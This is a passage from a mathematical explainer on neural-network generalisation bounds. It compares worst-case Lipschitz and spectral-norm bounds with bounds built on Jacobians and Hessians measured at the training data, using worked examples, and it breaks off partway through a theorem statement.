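# Generalisation bounds based on measured Jacobians and Hessians instead of worst-case Lipschitz constants

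## What do generalisation bounds, Jacobians and Hessians measure?

A generalisation bound is a mathematically guaranteed upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Statisticians have proved such bounds since about 1970. For neural networks, the classical bounds depend on the size of the weights (the adjustable numbers set during training) and on worst-case estimates of how much the network can amplify changes in its inputs. These bounds are usually too large to be useful. Newer bounds instead use derivatives at the training examples. First derivatives, collected in gradients and Jacobians, measure how fast an output or a loss changes as the weights or inputs change. Second derivatives, collected in a matrix called the Hessian, measure curvature, which is how fast those rates change.

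### Risk, gap and confidence

Suppose a sample $S$ holds $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, all independent draws from one unknown distribution $D$. A network with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f_w(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores that output against the label $y$. The loss might be 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between output and label. Two averages matter:

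$$L_D(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f_w(x),y),\qquad L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_w(x_i),y_i).$$

The population risk $L_D(w)$ is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution $D$, and the empirical risk $L_S(w)$ is the average loss on the training sample $S$. The generalisation gap is $L_D(w)-L_S(w)$. We can't compute $L_D(w)$ because we don't know $D$, and $L_S(w)$ tends to underestimate it because training chooses $w$ to make $L_S(w)$ small.

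*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives the general form of a bound as $L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+\epsilon(n,\delta)$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample. If $\delta=0.05$ and a hundred laboratories each collected their own $n$ examples, the inequality would fail for at most five of them on average, and a laboratory could not tell from its own data whether it was one of them.

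If the weights are fixed before seeing any data and the loss is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. Choosing the best of $M$ candidates after looking at the data changes $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $\ln(M/\delta)$. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical error of 26%. The extra term is 0.062, which gives a useful upper bound of about 32% on the population error at 95% confidence.

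Alquier's other example is a small neural network with 100 hidden units, weights that can only be $+1$ or $-1$, and greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks. Even if one of them classifies all of 10,000 training images correctly, the formula only guarantees an error rate of at most about 5.9, or 590%. (The tutorial prints 13.58, which is an arithmetic error.) This bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. With a million images, the bound would fall to 0.59, which is still higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin.

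### Two standard bounds

Counting candidates is hopeless when the weights are real numbers. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well the class of models can fit noise. Give each training example a random sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and look for the weights whose losses line up best with those signs:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{w}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)\Big].$$

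For losses between 0 and 1, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all weights in the class at once,

$$L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+2\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The middle term grows with the flexibility of the class. A class with a single member has zero complexity, because random signs average out to zero. At the other extreme, a class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample can put a loss of 1 exactly where the sign is $+1$. Its complexity is then one half, so the middle term, which is twice the complexity, equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. The complexity is that of the class of losses, not the class of models, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions*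 (2021) makes explicit.

The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares two samples. Replacing one example changes the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$, so that gap stays close to its average over samples. To bound this average, the proof replaces the unknown distribution with a second, imaginary sample. The two samples are interchangeable, so each pair of examples can be swapped according to a coin flip, which is the same as inserting random signs. The average gap is then at most the sum of two Rademacher averages, one for each sample.

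PAC-Bayes bounds take another route. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network whose weights come from a probability distribution, with a fresh random draw for each use. One fixes a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, the prior, and chooses another, $Q$, afterwards, the posterior. The theorem is due to McAllester, with a later improvement by Maurer. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues quote, for losses between 0 and 1, it reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $Q$ at once,

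$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero only if the two are the same. The square root therefore depends mostly on how far learning from the data has moved the posterior, with a small logarithmic term for the confidence level.

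Most applications to neural networks use Gaussian noise around the trained weights. If $P=\mathcal N(w_0,\sigma^2 I)$ and $Q=\mathcal N(w,\sigma^2 I)$, with the same variance in every direction, the divergence is simply

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The number of weights drops out only because the variances are equal. By the general formula in Alquier, a posterior whose standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8 per weight to the KL divergence. For a network with a million weights, that is about 1.8 million, even if the weights have not moved.

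With equal variances, $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and trained weights at distance 10 from the centre of the prior, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ gives a divergence of 5,000 and adds 0.50 to the bound. Increasing the noise to $\sigma=0.5$ reduces the divergence to 200 and the added amount to 0.10. But larger noise also raises the first term on the right, the average training loss of the noisy weights. How quickly that loss rises depends on its curvature, which is why the Hessian appears in these bounds.

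The theorem covers the average loss over random draws. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point out in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that people often deploy a single fixed network, and that a guarantee for it needs a further step called derandomisation.

### Worst-case constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ such that $\|g(a)-g(b)\|\le L\|a-b\|$ for every pair of points $a$ and $b$. It is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch a distance. The smoothness constant, usually written $\beta$, is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of $g$. When the derivatives exist, $L$ is the largest slope anywhere in the domain and $\beta$ is the largest curvature in absolute value.

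The function $g(t)=t^2$ on the interval from $-10$ to $10$ has Lipschitz constant 20 and smoothness constant 2. On the whole real line, its smoothness constant is still 2, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant. At $t=0.1$ its slope is only 0.2, yet a bound based on the interval's Lipschitz constant uses a slope of 20 even if every data point is near zero. In deep networks, this kind of overestimate can multiply from layer to layer.

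Lipschitz constants enter the Rademacher bound through Talagrand's contraction lemma, which Bandeira and colleagues prove. If the loss is an $L$-Lipschitz function of the model's output, the complexity of the losses is at most $L$ times the complexity of the outputs. For linear models with weight norm at most $B$ and inputs of norm at most $r$, the complexity of the outputs is at most $Br/\sqrt n$. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most $LBr/\sqrt n$, regardless of which weights training found.

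Some worst-case constants barely loosen a generalisation bound. The logistic loss, for example, is 1-Lipschitz in the model's score, whatever the model. A worst-case Lipschitz constant for the network itself can loosen the bound more, because the network may be steepest far from any real input.

### Four first derivatives

Papers on this subject use "gradient" and "Jacobian" for several different objects, which we can distinguish using a network with two weights. The input $x$ is a number, a hidden unit computes $h=w_1x$, and the output is $f_w(x)=w_2h=w_1w_2x$. There is one training example, $x=1$ with label $y=6$, and the loss is $(f_w(x)-y)^2$. After training, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, so the network fits the example exactly.

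| Name | Derivative of | With respect to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | the average training loss | the weights | $(0,0)$ |
| Parameter Jacobian | the network's outputs at one example | the weights | $(w_2x,\,w_1x)=(3,2)$ |
| Input Jacobian | the network's outputs at one example | the input | $w_1w_2=6$ |
| Interlayer Jacobian | one layer's activations at one example | an earlier layer's activations | $w_2=3$ |

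In a network with $k$ outputs, $p$ weights and $d$ input coordinates, the parameter Jacobian is a $k\times p$ matrix and the input Jacobian is a $k\times d$ matrix. The loss gradient is a vector of length $p$. An interlayer Jacobian has one row per unit in the later layer and one column per unit in the earlier layer.

By the chain rule, the loss gradient at one example is the transposed parameter Jacobian times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) starts its analysis from this formula. For squared loss, the second factor is proportional to the residual, the difference between output and label, and *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) writes the gradient as Jacobian times residual. Once the network fits its data, the residuals are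 zero, so the loss gradient is also zero, as in the first row, however large the Jacobian is. A small loss gradient at the end of training therefore shows that training has finished, but the outputs may still be sensitive to the weights.

The parameter and input Jacobians are different objects, but the first layer ties them together. The input reaches the rest of the network only through the product $W_1x$, where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix. Write $u$ for the derivative of a single output with respect to that product. The derivative with respect to $W_1$ is then $ux^\top$, with norm $\|u\|\,\|x\|$, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is $W_1^\top u$, with norm at most $\|W_1\|_{\mathrm{op}}\|u\|$, where $\|W_1\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Dividing one by the other gives

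$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|.$$

In the example, both sides equal 6. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) uses a version of this inequality to derive smoothness in the inputs from flatness in the weights. The inequality weakens as $\|x\|$ shrinks and gives no bound if a training input is exactly zero.

### The loss Hessian and its two parts

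The loss Hessian is the $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the $p$ weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The Hessian trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, a small trace means that the loss rises slowly as the weights move slightly in a random direction. Researchers call such a minimum flat, and they call a minimum with a large trace sharp.

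Differentiating the loss gradient once more splits the Hessian in two, because a change in the weights alters both the slope of the loss and the Jacobian. For one example, following Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*,

$$\nabla_w^2\,\ell=\underbrace{J^\top A\,J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{k} g_c\,\nabla_w^2 f_c}_{\text{network curvature}},$$

where $J$ is the parameter Jacobian, $g$ and $A$ are the gradient and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $f_c$ is the $c$-th output. The loss Hessian is the average of this over the sample.

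The Gauss–Newton part contains only first derivatives of the network, squared and weighted by the curvature of the loss. For a convex loss it has no negative eigenvalues, and for a model that is linear in its weights it is the whole Hessian, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out. The other part contains the network's second derivatives and is called the "functional Hessian" or "Nonlinear Modeling Error", among other names.

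For squared loss, $\ell=\|f_w(x)-y\|^2$, the gradient in the outputs is $g=2(f_w(x)-y)$ and the curvature is $A=2I$. If the network fits every training example, $g$ is zero throughout, the network-curvature part disappears, and taking the trace leaves

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla_w^2L_S(w)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\|J_i\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the parameter Jacobian at example $i$. The trace of the Hessian and the average squared Jacobian are then one measurement under two names. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use the identity for a transformer that computes its target function exactly. Miyagawa has it without the factor of 2, having defined the loss with a factor of one half.

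In the two-weight example the squared norm of the parameter Jacobian is $3^2+2^2=13$, so the trace should be 26. Differentiating $(w_1w_2-6)^2$ twice at $w=(2,3)$ gives

$$\nabla_w^2L_S=\begin{pmatrix}18&12\\12&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and $18+8=26$. The eigenvalues are 26 and 0. The flat direction is $(2,-3)$: raising $w_1$ a little while lowering $w_2$ in that proportion leaves their product, and hence the output, unchanged to first order.

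If the label changes to 5 and the weights stay the same, the residual becomes 1. The off-diagonal entries rise from 12 to 14, and the eigenvalues become about 27.9 and $-1.9$. One direction now curves downwards, but the trace is still 26. The downward curve can't be detected from the trace because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) warns about the extreme case, a saddle point that looks perfectly flat when measured by the trace because its eigenvalues sum to zero.

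The trace stayed exactly the same because of a peculiarity of the model. With $w_2$ held fixed, the output is linear in $w_1$, and vice versa, so the network-curvature part has zeros on its diagonal. Plain networks with ReLU activations (which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero) share this property away from the activation's kink. It fails for a one-weight model with output $w^2$ and label $-1$, whose loss $(w^2+1)^2$ has its minimum at $w=0$, where the Jacobian is 0 and the Hessian is 4. This case shows that the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Hessian can differ at a minimum where some error remains, although Best McKay and colleagues remark that the two are identical at a minimum.

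The last layer of a network is linear in its own weights, so there the identity needs no assumption about training error. For a squared loss averaged over the outputs, *Flatland* (2026) computes that layer's share of the trace as twice the sum of one and the average squared norm of the features entering the layer. The one comes from the biases, the constants that the layer adds to its outputs. When the features collapse to nearly zero, only the biases still contribute, which explains why a trace of exactly 2 sometimes appears in training.

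Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With this loss, the Gauss–Newton trace can change even when the parameter Jacobian stays the same. The curvature of the loss in the outputs is $A=\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^\top$, where $q$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. For two classes, this weights the Gauss–Newton part by $q_1(1-q_1)$. Raising the network's confidence in the correct class from 50% to 99% cuts the weight from 0.25 to 0.0099, so for a fixed Jacobian the trace falls about 25-fold.

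## Why are bounds based on weight norms so loose?

Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_{\mathrm{op}}$, and a ReLU adds no further stretching. A network with $m$ such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\|W_1\|_{\mathrm{op}}\cdots\|W_m\|_{\mathrm{op}}$. This product is easy to compute and requires no data, but it grows exponentially with depth if the norms exceed 1. Twenty layers of norm 2 give a product of about a million.

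### Two bounds with the same product

The best-known norm-based bounds also use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Let $\widehat L_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all weights and all $\gamma>0$ at once, a ReLU network satisfies

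$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\le\widehat L_\gamma(w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_F\,R_w}{\gamma\,n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R_w=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^m\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $h$ is the largest layer width, $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared input norms, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ of a transposed weight matrix is the sum of the lengths of the original matrix's rows, one per unit. The reference matrices $M_i$ can be any matrices chosen before seeing the data, such as zero for a plain network or the identity for a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input.

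Dividing by the margin is essential. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a bound that depended only on the margins, and shrank as they grew, could be made arbitrarily small. In the bound above, the product also doubles, so its ratio to the margin stays the same.

The product comes from a layer-by-layer approximation. The proof replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite list and counts how many lists of matrices it needs. If the approximation error entering layer $i$ is $e_{i-1}$, and the replacement matrix adds an error of $\epsilon_i$, the error leaving the layer is at most

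$$e_i\le\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}\,e_{i-1}+\epsilon_i.$$

An error made in layer $i$ can grow by a factor of up to the product of the norms of all later layers. The norms of all earlier layers limit how large the inputs to layer $i$ can be, and larger inputs require a finer list. Each layer's contribution therefore contains the norms of all the other layers. Choosing the $\epsilon_i$ optimally gives the exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$.

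Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached the same product by adding noise to the weights. For inputs of norm at most $r$, their bound is

$$L_D(w)\le\widehat L_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2m^2h\ln(mh)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2}+\ln\frac{mn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

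where $L_D(w)$ is the error rate on new data. The main step limits how far the outputs can move when each $W_i$ changes by a matrix $U_i$. If no $U_i$ has more than $1/m$ of the spectral norm of its $W_i$, then

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|\le e\,r\Big(\prod_i\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}\Big)\sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}}.$$

Each term of the sum describes a change in one layer, amplified as much as possible by all the others. The factor $e\approx2.72$ accounts for changes in several layers at once.

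The proof then uses Gaussian noise small enough that, with probability at least one half, no output moves by more than $\gamma/4$ at any allowed input. If every layer has spectral norm $\beta$, the noise's standard deviation is proportional to $\gamma/\beta^{m-1}$. The noise level cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proof uses a grid of values for $\beta$. The prior is centred at zero and has the same variance, so a larger product of spectral norms means less noise and a larger KL divergence.

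Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is never better than the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. They also compare their bound with one based on parameter counting. Even if the product, the input norm and the margin together contributed only a factor of about 1, their bound would be tighter only if $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2$ were well below $h/m$. That requires weight matrices that stretch strongly in relatively few directions.

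Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) remove the factor $\ln(mh)$ in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They control the length of one random vector instead of the spectral norm of a random matrix in every layer, and they let the noise differ between directions. However, their general version replaces $h\ln(mh)$ with $h^2$, which makes the main term about 11 times larger for five layers of width 1,000, ignoring constants.

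Another version replaces the width with the number of classes $k$, on the grounds that only $k$ directions in each layer's weights can affect $k$ outputs. With ten classes, the main term would be about 29 times smaller than in the 2017 bound. But the proof needs one set of directions that works for every input, and the directions usually change between inputs. Yi and colleagues say that only the general version applies to networks without the assumed structure. Both versions keep the product of spectral norms.

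*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most norm-based bounds still depend on the product of the layers' weight norms. It also mentions a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks, but that bound uses the average training error of randomly drawn weights.

### A product of 100,000 and a Jacobian of 1

Suppose a network has five layers, each with the weight matrix

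$$W=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

followed by a ReLU. Every data point has a negative first coordinate and a positive second. For the input $(-1,1)$, the first matrix gives $(-10,1)$ and the ReLU turns this into $(0,1)$. The other four layers leave $(0,1)$ unchanged. Small changes to the first input coordinate have no effect, and changes to the second pass through at their original size. The input Jacobian at every data point is therefore

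$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with spectral norm 1, while the product of the layer norms is $10^5$.

If the inputs lie close to $(-1,1)$ and all belong to the second class, the margin is about 1. In the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, with $M_i=0$, the second factor of $R_w$ is $5^{3/2}\times1.1\approx12.3$, so $R_w$ is about 1.2 million. Without constants and logarithms, the main term falls below 1 only with more than three trillion examples. If we could replace the product with the measured value of 1, about 300 examples would be enough.

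In this example, the product equals the true Lipschitz constant, because at the input $(1,1)$ the network stretches changes in the first coordinate by 100,000. The bound is loose only because of where the data lie. In other networks, the product can also exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Another reason, given in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that the product is valid for any 1-Lipschitz activation and does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If absolute values replaced the ReLUs in the example, the weight norms would stay the same, but the input Jacobian at $(-1,1)$ would have norm 100,000.

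A network with a small input Jacobian can still be sensitive to small changes in its weights. Changing the upper-right entry of the second matrix from 0 to 0.001 turns $(0,1)$ into $(0.001,1)$, which the last three layers map to $(1,1)$, so the margin vanishes. But the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues allows far less noise than even this sensitivity would suggest, with a standard deviation of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The resulting KL divergence is about $1.6\times10^{16}$.

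Measurements on trained networks show similar gaps. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared the product of layer-wise Lipschitz constants with the largest input Jacobian norm at the training points. For a small ReLU classifier with two-dimensional inputs, the product was 389 and the largest training Jacobian norm was 136. A dense search of the input square found a maximum of about 144, so the largest norm at the training points was close to the true Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50, an image classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm on 200,000 ImageNet images. The true constant lies between the two, but computing it exactly is intractable in general.

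Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the margin-normalised measure of Bartlett and colleagues for networks with nine hidden layers trained on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The measure ranged from $2\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{16}$, while the test error exceeded the training error by only about 0.02. Dividing the smallest value by the 60,000 training images and taking the square root still gives more than 100,000.

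The measure may still help to compare networks. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, another image classifier, on images with either true or random labels, the product of norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. A quantity can therefore track the generalisation gap without giving a useful guarantee of its size.

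### Bounds that grow with more data

Bounds based on weight norms can have enormous constants, and they can also grow with the sample size while the test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but both spectral-norm bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by about 63% and makes the bounds nearly five times as large.

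This growth comes from the weights, since the product of their spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to $n$ and their distance from their starting point rose at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Measuring distance from a different point would not help much, because networks trained from the same start on two separate samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches (more examples per training step), so the growth does not occur in every training setup.

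Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether these bounds are loose because they rely on uniform convergence. This strategy, which Rademacher bounds use, is to bound the largest gap between training and test error over a whole class of models at once. Nagarajan and Kolter built a classification problem in which uniform convergence must fail even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

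Each input has two parts. The first, $x_1=2yu$, contains the label $y=\pm1$ along a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second, $x_2$, is Gaussian noise in many more dimensions than there are examples, with a squared length of about 32. One gradient step from zero gives a linear classifier with weights

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

On a new example, the first part adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise adds almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier therefore works well. On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy inside $w_2$ and adds about 32, for a total of 36.

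If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score becomes $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is just as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every classifier. Since each classifier has its own bad sample, at least one good classifier and its bad sample must remain. The bound then has to cover the gap between a population error near 0 and a sample error of 1, so it is nearly vacuous.

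A network trained in the ordinary way showed the same effect. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.1. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new set, even though the set had the same distribution as the training set.

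These results do not rule out every bound. They concern two-sided uniform convergence, which also limits how far the sample error can exceed the population error, and they leave open whether such bounds work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. But Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds and to bounds that assign a different value to each network, so replacing norms with measured derivatives does not automatically avoid the problem.

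### Why the measured Jacobian cannot simply replace the product

Bartlett and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearities, or whether a better lower bound could rule this out. In the five-layer example, the worst-case slope of the ReLU is 1, but the slope at the first unit of the first layer is 0 for every data point. Gat and colleagues later partly answered this question with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses gradient norms averaged over the data.

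A proof that uses only the weight norms cannot remove their product from the bound. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks grows at least in proportion to the largest product of norms that the class allows. The five-layer example shows why. If the class allows any layer with norm at most 10, it contains the network with five copies of $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$ and also the one with five copies of $\operatorname{diag}(1,10)$. On the same data, the second network has an input Jacobian of norm 100,000, and a bound for the whole class has to cover it.

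Keeping only the networks whose Jacobians are small at the training points does not exclude networks that oscillate rapidly between those points. For example, suppose that inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and that the label is $+1$ above one half and $-1$ below. Given 100 training points, let $f$ equal the correct label on a plateau one millionth wide around each point. Everywhere else, let $f$ zigzag between $-1$ and $+1$ a thousand times, apart from short connecting pieces. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent this function exactly.

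This network has zero training error, a margin-like score of 1 at every training point and an average training Jacobian of 0. Its test error is about 50%, the same as guessing, because the plateaus cover only a ten-thousandth of the interval. Any bound consisting only of the training error, a multiple of the average training Jacobian and a small sampling term would therefore be false. The worst-case Lipschitz constant reflects the problem, because it is at least as large as the slope of the zigzags, which is about 4,000.

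Measured Jacobians are hard to use in a proof because training chooses the network after seeing the data. The average Jacobian on a large sample is usually close to the population average if the network was chosen beforehand, but this reasoning doesn't cover a network trained on that sample. Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, point out that standard proofs need a class of functions fixed in advance, whereas a condition on the training Jacobians makes the class depend on the sample. The Rademacher proof swaps points between two samples, and each swap would then change the class. The restricted class also has the largest possible complexity, because functions that are flat around each training point can satisfy the condition and still produce any pattern of labels on the sample.

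Real networks may be much smoother between training points than the zigzag. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and formed a million weighted averages of them. The Jacobian norms were larger at these averages than at the training images, but by less than a factor of 2. This makes it more plausible that measured Jacobians describe trained networks, but a proof still has to exclude the zigzag by some other means.

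One way is to restrict the other functions in the class. The proof can limit weight norms or smoothness in advance, so that small derivatives at the training points also restrict how the function behaves at other inputs. It can also change the loss, as Wei and Ma do, so that large Jacobians count as errors wherever they occur.

PAC-Bayes proofs add noise to the weights. The zigzag network needs finely tuned weights to keep its tiny plateaus on the training points, so even slight noise would shift the plateaus and raise the training loss. When the noise is small, derivatives at the training points help to estimate this rise. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noise may also suppress the part of a network that memorises its sample, which could explain why bounds are often stronger for noisy networks than for the original ones.

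A proof can also analyse the training algorithm, using gradients measured during the run. It has to account for how strongly the final weights depend on the particular examples in the sample. Restricting the class to networks that training produces is not enough, as the example with reversed noise shows.

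## How can Jacobians at the training points replace Lipschitz constants?

Wei and Ma deal with networks like the zigzag by changing the loss to count an input as an error if the network is much steeper there than at the training points. The zigzag network then has a loss of 0 on its training sample and almost 1 on new data, and the proof has to bound the gap between the two losses. An earlier method avoids this problem by proving a guarantee for a compressed copy of the network instead.

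### A guarantee for a compressed copy

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) return to counting candidates in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. Suppose a smaller network has $q$ parameters, each with $r$ possible values, so that there are only $r^q$ candidates. If its outputs match those of the trained network to within $\gamma$ on every training example, its error rate is at most $\widehat L_\gamma(w)$, the trained network's margin error on the sample, plus a term of order $\sqrt{q\ln r/n}$.

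The smallest possible $q$ depends on how later layers change the compression error. Arora and colleagues fix $k$ random matrices with entries $\pm1$ before seeing the data, and store only a weight matrix's inner product with each. Rebuilding the matrix from these $k$ numbers leaves an error that resembles Gaussian noise, spread over all directions. A layer's actual input tends to lie along directions that later layers amplify, so the noise shrinks relative to the input as both pass through those layers. They tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, by adding noise with a tenth of the norm of a layer's input. The relative error shrank rapidly in later layers.

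Jacobians measure this effect. For a vector $z$ entering a block of layers with Jacobian $J$, consider the ratio

$$\frac{\|Jz\|}{\|J\|_F\,\|z\|}.$$

The smallest value of this ratio over the training set is the block's "interlayer cushion". If $J=\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$, the ratio is 0.995 for a $z$ along the first coordinate and 0.0995 for a $z$ along the second. The number of parameters needed for layer $i$ grows as $1/(\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2)$, which contains no product of spectral norms. Here $\mu_i$ is the cushion of the layer's weight matrix, and $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest interlayer cushion between layer $i$ and any later layer.

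On CIFAR-10, the best earlier bound implied a sample size of about $10^{15}$ for VGG-19, and the compression bound was orders of magnitude smaller. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and some factors of depth. After compression, one late layer with 2.4 million parameters had only about 23,000 effective parameters, but the sixth layer had 3.5 million, more than its 590,000 actual parameters. The seven layers that Arora and colleagues list add up to about 4.2 million effective parameters, far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound is still vacuous.

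The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network. Arora and colleagues suggested fixing this by proving that the stability measured on the training data holds for all inputs, but left this for future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later used a more general framework to extend the compression bounds to the original network.

### Wei and Ma's theorem

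Wei and Ma, who presented their theorem at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, bound the error of the original network directly. The network has $m$ weight matrices with a smooth activation function between them, and it classifies every training example correctly. The theorem uses three measurements on the training data:

- $\gamma$, the smallest margin
- $t$, the largest norm of any input or hidden layer
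- $\sigma$, the largest spectral norm of any interlayer Jacobian

If $t$ and $\sigma$ are at least 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on new data satisfies

$$L_D(w)\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}+m^3\sigma^2\big)\,t\,A+m^2\sigma\,B}{\sqrt n}+m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

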